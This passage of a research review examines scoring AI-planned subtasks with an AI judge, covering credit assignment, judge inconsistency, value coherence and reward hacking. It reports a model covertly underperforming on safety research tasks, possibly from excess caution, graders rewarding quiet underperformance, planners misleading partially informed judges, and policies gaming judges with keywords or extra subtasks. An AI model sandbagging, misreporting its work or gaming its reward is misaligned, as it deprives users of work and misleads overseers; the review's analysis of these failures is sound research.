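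This helps the judge even less, because it starts from the values of the wholes, which the judge doesn't know. Brown also limits the defence to parts that cannot exist on their own. Half of a painting can exist on its own, and if the painting is good because its halves contrast, neither half contains that value. Brown thinks such cases may be quite common among material objects. Partial solutions resemble the halves of the painting, because each exists on its own and gets its own score.

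### Scoring the difference a part makes

If the value of a part depends on the rest, the judge could instead score how much the part changes the value of the whole. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, used this idea to coordinate the routers that send data through a network. The difference reward for part $i$ is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $G$ is the value of the whole, $z$ is everything that happened, and $z_{-i}$ is the same record with part $i$ and whatever it affected replaced by a fixed default. They call it the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. The proof that it works is short. The second term doesn't depend on what part $i$ does, so a change to part $i$ raises $D_i$ exactly when it raises $G$.

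Wolpert and Tumer also show that it isn't enough for separate scores to add up to the value of the whole. Suppose two routers each have one packet to send. Sending $x$ packets through a shared link costs $x^3$ in total, while sending one packet through a router's private link costs 2. A router that ignores the other will choose the shared link, expecting a cost of 1. If both do this, the total cost is 8, instead of the 4 it would have been if both had used their private links.

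In the medical example, the first drug has a difference reward of −10 − 2 = −12, and the second −10 − 3 = −13. Both scores are correctly negative, since dropping either drug would help. But they add up to −25, while the plan is worth −10, because each score includes the interaction between the drugs. Mai and colleagues therefore could not simply put difference rewards into their sum.

The more serious problem is that calculating $D_i$ requires evaluating the whole twice, once with the part and once with a default in its place, and the judge can't do either. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) states that the method needs either the complete reward function or a resettable simulator, and warns that the choice of default can cause problems. For example, the default for a booking message could be no message or a standard polite one, and the two would give different scores.

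Researchers who use difference rewards usually have such a simulator. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), for example, replays one step of a simulated fire without one agent's firefighting. Other methods train a model to estimate the outcome without an agent's action, but they learn from experience that includes a measured reward for the whole team. Mai and colleagues' verifier could provide that reward for correctness, but not for values.

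### What the judge assumes about the parts it can't see

A judge that sees only a booking message has to make assumptions about the rest of the plan. Suppose the message mentions a guest's illness, and the judge would score it 2 if the guest had agreed to share that and −8 otherwise. If the judge is 90% sure that an earlier subtask obtained consent, the expected score is 1. If it is 50% sure, the expected score is −3. The judge's values are the same in both cases. Verdicts that look inconsistent across subtasks may therefore come from different assumptions about unseen parts, and evaluators who don't control for these assumptions would wrongly attribute the inconsistency to the judge's values.

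Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of this problem. In their model, people care about certain features of what an AI does, such as whether its code is secure. The true value of the behaviour is

$$G=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega,$$

where $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how much people like it. But an evaluator can score only the features they believe are present, so $\epsilon_\omega$, the believed strength, replaces $\lambda_\omega$. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré mention, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball, when it was only in front of it.

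In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The evaluator would have given the same scores whether they hated security holes or loved them, so a system that tried to infer their values from the scores could conclude that security holes are good. A fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a hole, removes the ambiguity, provided that developers know what the evaluator believed about each piece.

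Lang and Forré prove that feedback is enough to recover the true values if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators believed they saw. A harmful interaction can easily break this condition. If no prescription, seen by itself, ever makes the judge think that two drugs will clash, its scores contain no information about how bad a clash would be. More examples of single prescriptions would not help, but examples that showed some of them together would.

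Lang and Forré assume that value is a sum over features, but a feature can belong to a whole course of events. A harmful interaction between drugs can therefore be a feature of its own, so the assumption doesn't bring back the problem of adding. They also acknowledge that developers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, and propose using AI models to approximate those beliefs.

The planner may also learn to exploit the judge's assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a study of feedback from people who see only part of an AI's behaviour, proves that maximising their approval can go wrong in two ways. The AI either makes people overestimate it more than they would if it behaved in the best way, or sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. A planner could cause overestimation by wording a subtask as "send the details the guest agreed to share" when no other subtask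 had asked for the guest's agreement.

### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measured a similar problem with probabilities. In one example, four AI models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the year's largest stock-market launch by a US AI start-up. Each model was given only the question about its own sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, but they came to 250%.

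The main experiment used 1,876 sets of logically related forecasting questions. Four models answered every question in a set, and software adjusted each model's answers until they were consistent with the rules of probability. Kotawala then built a combined forecast by taking each answer from a randomly chosen model. The combined forecast violated the rules in 94% of sets where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, 66% of those with an event and its opposite, 43% of those with "A or B", and 33% of those with "A and B".

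These shares overstate the problem because they count even tiny violations. About half of the 1,770 sets that Kotawala used to simulate bets were so close to coherent (within 0.004 on the paper's distance measure) that correcting them made no measurable difference to the results.

Mixing different models also caused much of the incoherence, whereas Mai and colleagues use a single judge. When Kotawala repeated the test with four separate runs of one model, between 22% and 60% of the average incoherence remained, depending on the type of question. Using more capable models made the incoherence smaller but not less frequent. On questions with several mutually exclusive outcomes, these models were incoherent in 97.8% of sets, but their average incoherence was 39% lower.

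Kotawala gave the models more context on 20 sets: the other outcomes, the rule that the chances must add up to 100%, and one another's earlier answers. Average incoherence fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no set became fully coherent. When a planner with strong reasoning could question the other models repeatedly and submit the combined forecast itself, there was no incoherence in 200 trials. Making the answers fit together this way requires seeing all of them, and in Mai and colleagues' framework only the planner does.

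The percentages don't transfer to values, because they depend on the rules of probability, which determine exactly which combinations of answers are wrong. No comparable rules exist for privacy or fairness. Kotawala's repair method, which moves the answers to the nearest coherent set, also needs developers to state every constraint.

The more relevant result is Kotawala's main theorem, that coherent components are guaranteed to produce a coherent whole only if no constraint links them. Some values impose such constraints. For example, five subtasks can each cost a reasonable $30 but together exceed a $100 budget, and checking each one more carefully would not reveal the problem. Developers can write down a budget, but for most values they would have to discover the constraints first.

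### People judging parts of a book

The closest historical test with human judges is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels too long for it to read at once. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People compared summaries at each level, judging each one only against the text the model had directly received, and no reward passed from one level to another.

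People who had read the books gave over 5% of the best model's summaries six points out of seven, a score that some human-written summaries also received. Training on only the first dozen or so passages of each book, plus the summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on every level. This is mildly encouraging for part-to-complete generalization.

On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than human ones, and summaries of whole books scored lower than those from any individual subtask. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from one level to the next. The people judging a higher-level summary could not catch an error already present in the text it summarized, because they treated that text as correct.

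Some errors were invisible even at the lowest level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model was given only this passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. A careful person with the same passage could easily have approved that summary. Wu and colleagues also point to themes that build through many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the theme disappears even though every chapter summary is reasonable.

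The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from such interactions and how much from ordinary mistakes. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody would need to divide this task today. But the same problem arises whenever a task is too large for the judge.

### What the proposed remedies can fix

The most obvious remedy is to give the judge more context, though it isn't among the three that Mai and colleagues propose. Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original book when a summary was confusing, but decided against it because their models couldn't read enough text and it would have complicated the work.

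Context creates a new problem when the scores are added. If the judge sees both prescriptions each time, it may subtract the full 15 points from each. One solution is to score the parts in order, giving each the change it makes to the plan so far:

$$V(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[V(s_1,\dots,s_i)-V(s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big].$$

If an empty plan is worth 0, this sum always equals the value of the whole plan. The first drug scores 3 and the second −13, for a correct total of −10. But judging the last part requires knowing about all the others. That may still be easier than judging the whole plan from scratch, since a pharmacist can spot that a new drug clashes with an old one without reassessing the entire treatment. How much easier it is for other tasks is an empirical question.

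Mai and colleagues' advice to balance the difficulty of the subtasks helps only if it happens to keep interacting choices together. The judge would see the clash if one subtask covered both prescriptions, but not if they were split between two equally difficult subtasks. It would be better to divide a task where its choices interact least, even if the subtasks are then unequal in difficulty. But the planner decides where to divide the task, and it gains by separating choices that the judge would reject together.

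Restricting how the planner may assemble the parts prevents harm that comes from repetition or a complicated order of steps, as with the eighteen restaurant bookings. It doesn't prevent the harm from the two drugs, because even a very strict rule would allow a plan that prescribes one and then the other.

Of the three, only a summary of the complete solution is meant to show the judge how the parts combine. But it can leave out details that matter, as the chapter summaries did. Mai and colleagues hope that the planner would still learn from the judge's evaluation what people really want. A more dependable version might replace the general summary with complete lists of particular things, such as every drug prescribed, every dollar spent and every piece of personal information disclosed. Software could compile some of these lists without relying on the planner, and a human-level judge could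 check a list of ten drugs even if it couldn't follow the rest of the treatment plan. However, the lists would catch only the kinds of interaction that developers had anticipated.

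## How stable the verdicts and values of AI models are

A complete list of the drugs in a treatment plan helps only if the judge reaches the same verdict whenever it is given the same list. Researchers have measured this stability in millions of trials. Current models usually repeat their verdicts when one option is clearly better, but often change them when the options are close. Their broad ranking of outcomes is also steady, but how much of one value they give up for another depends on the task.

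### Agreement on preferences and on facts

Norman and colleagues had 21 AI judges from nine developers make about 541,000 judgements on pairs of responses from three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which response human experts preferred, JudgeBench records which one is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen response with a rejected one. The table gives the range across the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
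|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench (chosen or rejected) | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 |

The best judge on correctness, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.875, but no judge scored much above 0.5 on human preferences. Newer models have also improved on correctness but not on human preferences. Across three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench, while on MT-Bench it was 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46.

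Disagreement among human raters explains part of this ceiling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of only about 63% for how often human raters agree with one another on MT-Bench comparisons. No judge can closely match a standard that varies this much. But matching human preferences and judging checkable questions also seem to be separate abilities. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Developers who chose a judge for its record on checkable questions would therefore know little about how well it matched human preferences, which is closer to what Mai and colleagues need.

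### How a judge can repeat itself and still be biased

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing every pair in both orders and calculating

$$B = \left|\Pr[\text{first response wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

Each response comes first once, so a judge that ignored the order and always named a winner would pick the first response exactly half of the time. Its $B$ would be 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a $B$ of 0.002. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the largest bias, 0.192. But Qwen was also the most repeatable of the 16 judges given both tests: its verdicts agreed across repeated runs at a rate of 0.992.

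The two results are compatible because repeating a run keeps the responses in the same order. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdicts every time, yet have the largest possible bias, 0.5. If a judge always names a winner and changes its choice on a share $f$ of the pairs when the order changes, its bias is at most $f/2$, so Qwen's bias of 0.192 requires it to change at least 38% of its choices.

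Most judges did better than this. When the order changed, the median judge reversed its verdict on about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so harder pairs do not always make a judge less stable. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in several models to make the comparison fair, and those judges might reverse fewer verdicts with it on.

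Mai and colleagues' judge scores one partial solution at a time, so there is no first and second response. Position bias matters to their assumption mainly because it shows that developers cannot infer one kind of stability from another. A judge that always gives an identical partial solution the same score may still change the score when the planner rewords the subtask. Developers can correct for position bias simply by asking the judge in both orders and treating a reversal as a tie. But a subtask can be worded in countless ways, so they cannot average over all of them.

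### Repeated runs and reversed orders

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often a judge changes its verdict when it compares the same responses repeatedly. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the questions, but on 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The highest share was 56%, which is possible because the judges could also call a tie. Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses, so position probably caused some of these changes.

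The judges also scored each response separately from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two responses differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so the judges often picked a winner between responses they scored almost equally.

Voting reduced the randomness. On average, eleven runs were enough for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 runs with 95% probability. But a vote can only recover the verdict that the judge usually gives, which may be wrong or depend on the prompt's wording. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested, and more runs with either prompt would not have revealed this.

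Feng and colleagues tested 13 models of different sizes as judges on 650 questions. They collected six answers to each question and had each judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from one model, so they were similar in quality. The table shows the share of pairs that received conflicting verdicts in the two orders.

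| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The best model was more consistent across the two orders than the 20 graduate students, who judged a sample of 50 questions. This comparison favours the models because different students saw each order, so the human figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people. The hard set is more relevant here because a planner in training also produces many similar attempts at one task.

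Another result from Feng and colleagues is more worrying for a framework that adds scores. They checked whether a judge reached the same verdict on two answers when it scored them separately as when it compared them directly. GPT-5-Chat's verdicts matched on 78% of the easy pairs and 42% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest judge when the order of the answers changed, the figures were 69% and 33%. Tied scores probably explain many of the mismatches, but how well a judge compares answers directly is still weak evidence of how well it scores them.

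Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge first wrote a list of criteria for the question and then applied it to every pair, its order conflicts fell by 16%, a modest improvement. A developer could give the judge one fixed set of criteria for all the subtasks of a task, but a list that covers both a restaurant search and a booking message would have to be more general than one written for a single question.

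### Are inconsistent verdicts on close calls harmless?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this kind of evidence makes judges look worse than they are. In the Bradley–Terry model, if item $i$ is stronger than item $j$ by a gap $\Delta$, then

$$\Pr[i \text{ beats } j] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by $|\Delta|$. If the items are almost equally good, both verdicts are about equally likely, so a reversal is normal and hardly affects the final ranking. If the gap is large, a reversal is strong evidence of an error. Ordinary consistency measures count both kinds of reversal equally, and most reversals come from close pairs.

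In one test, six models ranked 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, all of which humans had already rated. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict with the two texts in either order on 66% of the closest quarter of the readability pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, did very poorly by the usual measure, keeping its verdict on only 22% of all pairs. Yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs.

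Across the 12 combinations of model and text collection, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. This is a good reason not to reject a judge over its total number of reversals.

In a ranking of 200 texts, random errors largely cancel because each text takes part in many comparisons. This is a weaker defence of a judge whose scores developers add up, as in Mai and colleagues' algorithm, where each partial solution gets one score. Adding the scores still cancels some of the randomness. If the errors are independent, the true difference between two plans with ten parts can be ten times the difference between single parts, while the typical random error in the total is only about three times the error in a single score.

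A judge's small errors can add up to a wrong decision when they consistently favour one option. Suppose that plan B is 0.2 points better than plan A in each of ten subtasks, but the judge gives A 0.3 points too much in each because it favours A's style. Every comparison between parts is close, so by Brocai and Becker's argument, a wrong verdict on any one of them would do little harm. But over all ten subtasks, the judge scores A 1 point higher when B is 2 points better.

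Brocai and Becker limit their argument to rankings from pairwise comparisons, and they expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve. They found that every judge reversed some verdicts even on the most distant pairs, between 3% and 16% for all but the weakest model. They attribute these reversals to a real difference between what the model and the human raters counted as good, which more runs would not fix.

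### Evidence that models have coherent values

A judge with stable values could still give unstable verdicts if it applies the same priorities every time and only its estimate of each case varies. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

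To test whether the answers fitted together, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and looked for the values that best predicted the model's choices. If $d = \mu(x)-\mu(y)$ is the difference between two averages and $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances, the predicted probability is

$$\Pr[x \text{ preferred to } y] = \Phi(d/s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fits well only if the choices roughly follow a single ranking, and it fitted larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples contained a preference cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

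If outcomes as different as money, animal welfare and human lives fit on one scale, a judge might also use one scale for different subtasks. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. This result is encouraging for Mai and colleagues' first step, in which people train the judge on ordinary tasks and hope that its values carry over to other tasks.

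The method has two limitations as a test of a judge. It averages results over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent, and its position bias does not count as incoherence. More importantly, the model always answered the same bare question, so the experiment tested whether its preferences cohere in one setting, but Mai and colleagues need them to stay the same across many.

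### The task changes the trade-offs

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices, both in the original neutral form and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They named the task in one line before the question, and in another line after it they told the model to reason within that task before choosing. They did not ask the models to play a character. The whole study collected over 1.2 million choices.

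The test of values used 50 outcomes concerning human life, money, animals, world events and AI. The overall ranking was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, and preventing a nuclear war always ranked far above receiving a dollar. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, most often outcomes about animals, human lives and the model's own survival. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned as if for a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script task and for none in the other three tasks.

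Trade-off rates changed more than rankings. Trhlik and colleagues calculated how much of one outcome another was worth by dividing their utilities, and compared this ratio across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two settings, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The rate at which models exchanged money for a human life changed by a factor of about 1.9.

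These factors overstate the effect somewhat. The largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, even if nothing real has changed, and a ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The second problem probably explains why a tenth of the pairs changed by a factor of more than about 22. But random variation cannot explain all of the change. In a companion experiment on how models rank countries, the task significantly changed 37% of Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons, whereas rewording changed 10% and random sampling 5%. All five models also shifted in the same direction, towards countries of the Global South in the video script and towards those of the Global North in the neutral setting. Averaging over several runs would not remove such a shift, nor would using a panel of models that all shift the same way.

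Subtasks differ in context in much the same way. The task also determines who will read the result, how formal it should be and whose point of view it takes, and these differ between a message to dinner guests, a restaurant search and a booking form. If a judge weighs privacy against convenience differently in each, its weights $w_k(t)$ change with the subtask and it has no common scale. In the earlier example with two plans, the judge picked the worse one once it gave one subtask more than 1.5 times its proper weight. A factor of 1.55 between two settings is about that large, although trade-offs between lives and money may shift more or less than those between everyday values.

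The best objection is that a judge always does the same task, scoring. Developers could keep its instructions fixed and present the subtask only as material to assess, whereas Trhlik and colleagues told their models to reason as authors. Their models may also have been guessing what readers of a Reddit post would expect, and the experiment does not separate such guesses from a change in preferences. A judge with fixed instructions might therefore be steadier. But it still has to read the subtask to know what a good answer would be, so developers cannot completely hide the context.

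If the result carries over to judges, the steady broad ranking suggests that a judge would keep rejecting clearly terrible parts whatever the subtask, which is most of what the weak version of the assumption needs. The changing trade-off rates would be a direct problem for the strong version, because the sum depends on them. Greater capability may not help, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive.

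### Opposing requests

A planner might also word a subtask so that it presupposes an answer. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests the effect of similar wording with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from controversies described on Wikipedia. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are bad for workers, and the other asks why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development. Another model then scores how far the two responses express the same view, from 0 for complete contradiction to 100 for complete agreement.

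Scores ranged from 7 for a model without alignment training to 69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-5 scored 26 with reasoning and its chat version scored 19, so these models mostly argued whichever side the prompt requested. Refusals explain part of the difference, because refusing both prompts counts as full agreement and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 30% of prompts. They don't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 while refusing only 7%, although it also often replied that it lacked the information to answer.

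A model with a low score may still have values, because the prompts ask for an argument rather than a verdict, and a lawyer or a debating coach can argue either side on request. Gupta and colleagues therefore measure how readily a model accepts the premise of a request as much as what it values. Readily accepting premises is itself a weakness in a judge. If a subtask reads "explain to the restaurant why the guest's illness requires a quiet table", a judge that accepts the premise may never check whether the restaurant should know about the illness.

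### Small improvements and repeated questions

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested Mazeika and colleagues' claim by varying how desirable the outcomes were. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

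Models shown two versions of the same outcome picked the better one 97% of the time on average. Against the unrelated outcomes, however, only 59.5% of the sequences of seven versions stayed in order. A model could recognise that one version was better than another and still choose it less often over a third outcome. A judge could make the same mistake with two partial solutions, preferring the better one in a direct comparison but giving it the lower score.

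Reasoning improved coherence in every model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but the larger model was not always more coherent. The table shows the share of sequences that stayed in order.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning did not reliably help elsewhere, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%. With reasoning on, the models kept 89% of the sequences about life and species in order, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. If judges have the same weakness, their scores would be least reliable on the values that people dispute most often.

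A sequence fails the test if a better version wins even one fewer of its 20 trials than the version below it, so many failures are small, and the choices followed the order closely overall. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. The 59.5% is therefore a rough measure of coherence, and the contradictions between models' choices and their own direct comparisons are more informative.

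The results of Mazeika and colleagues and of Ajayi and colleagues could both be right, although Ajayi and colleagues present theirs as a challenge. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so preference cycles among them should be rare. Neighbouring versions of one outcome are close in value, and Brocai and Becker would expect most inconsistency there. Models may therefore rank outcomes coherently when their values are far apart but unreliably when they are close. The judge needs to rank close outcomes reliably whenever it compares similar plans.

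Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet, repeating the identical question five times for each tweet at a setting that allows little randomness. The models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the tweets, though they were very consistent on mathematics problems. Their most common answers were also often wrong. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3 gave its most common answer was 53 percentage points higher than its accuracy, and for GPT-4o the gap was 39 points. Predicting emoji is very different from judging values, and both models are old. But the result clearly shows instability and bias occurring together, and a majority vote would have removed only the instability.

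Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models' answers differed more from those of the closest country than any two countries' answers differed from each other. About half of a representative group of models varied less in their answers than the people of any single country did. A judge's values can therefore be quite uniform without matching those of any population it is supposed to represent. The feedback in Mai and colleagues' first step would have to correct this mismatch, and Zhang and colleagues found that some value preferences are hard to correct with prompts and need further training.

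### Less work under a different description

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on AI safety research without telling the user. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the report's main result, which comes from matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the work appeared to be safety research and about 16% when it appeared to be research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

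*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains that the two versions of each task used technically identical code and differed only in variable and function names, comments and documentation. The gap was still 5 percentage points without open refusals. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, but it has not established the cause.

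OpenAI measured how much work Astra completed, not how it scored work. The result still matters for Mai and colleagues because their judge writes each partial solution and then scores it. Suppose a subtask asks for a program that tests whether a monitoring system can miss an attack. If the description raises an ethical doubt, the judge might deliberately write a weak program without saying so. The same doubt could then raise the program's score, since a judge that disapproves of the work may rate an incomplete answer as more responsible. The program would score high on human values even though the judge had misled the people who wanted it.

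Something similar may already have happened in training. According to IT之家, OpenAI found that in some tests one of its automated graders rated quiet underperformance above open refusal and full completion. The gap between the two kinds of task grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not determine whether the grader had caused the increase.

The verifier might detect that the complete solution doesn't work, but the planner would lose the reward because of a fault in the judge's answer. The planner could then learn to describe subtasks so that they raise no ethical doubts. The judge would then do more of the work, but without the information it needs to score that work properly. Developers could reduce this conflict by having one model solve the subtasks and another score them, although two models with similar training might have the same doubts.

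## What happens when the judge's verdicts become a training reward

Tests of a judge usually measure its accuracy on answers that weren't written to get a high score from it. Training a planner on the judge's scores changes the answers being judged, because the planner learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including whatever the judge overrates. A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary partial solutions may therefore make many more on the trained planner's.

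*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote an AI system's instructions and detected that the judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords. The program then made the system begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords, and the scores rose although the preamble added no information. The judge also matched human labels on only 51.9% of the full set, although its developers had adjusted it until it matched them on 80% of a small subset.

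### Why the highest score is usually too high

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three terms:

$$J = h + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $h$ is the true value, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features that don't make an answer better, and $\epsilon$ is random noise.

Suppose the judge is unbiased and a planner picks the best-scoring of 100 candidate plans. Each score is the plan's true value plus noise, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 3.5. True value and noise vary equally, so each contributes about half of that. The judge is right on average across all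 100 plans but overrates the winner by about 1.8 points, and a test on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this.

Choosing by score still helps, since the winner's true value is 1.8 points above average, compared with 2.5 for the plan a perfect judge would choose. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score rises to about 5.4 and its true value to about 2.7. Noise of this kind inflates the scores without making the plans worse, and developers can remove the inflation by having the judge score the winner again.

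Scoring the winner again does not remove bias, because the same feature gets the same bonus every time. A planner can therefore learn to exploit the bias. If it gives up one point of true value to include a phrase that adds two points of bias, its score rises by one point and training reinforces the change, which is reward hacking. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example from training a model to predict how software environments respond. The model can raise its scores by inserting praise of its own predictions without making them more accurate.

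Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that as training against a learned reward model continued, true quality rose and then fell. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges that mark each answer against a list of criteria. They trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

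On science questions, the scores Sonnet gave fell by about 22 points from their peak. By then, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit. Sonnet may be a stricter grader, but constant strictness would lower its scores throughout training and wouldn't explain the drop.

In these experiments, the model in training wrote the text that the judge scored. Mai and colleagues' planner writes only the subtasks, so it has less influence, but wording that assumes a guest's consent can still mislead the judge. It is unknown how much weaker exploitation is when the influence is indirect.

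### Adding scores pays for extra subtasks

Mai and colleagues' reward is a sum of scores, so every positive score raises the total. This can mislead the planner even if the judge makes no mistakes and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. The table compares two ways of dividing the same task.

| | Five parts scoring 0.8 each | Ten parts scoring 0.7 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 7.0 |
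| Average | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Summing gives the second plan a 75% higher reward, even though each of its parts is worse. A planner could produce the extra parts by splitting one message into a greeting, a request and a closing line.

The experiments in *Stop Summation* show how quickly this can ruin training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using a process reward model to score each step of its reasoning. When they added up the scores, training collapsed at its 25th step. By the 80th, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training also collapsed when they added a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. That combination is close to Mai and colleagues' formula, although their verifier would check every task.

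Taking the minimum worked much better. Every step up to and including the weakest one gets the weakest step's score, and later steps get nothing, so good steps cannot make up for a bad one. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best version of the model averaged 49.3%.

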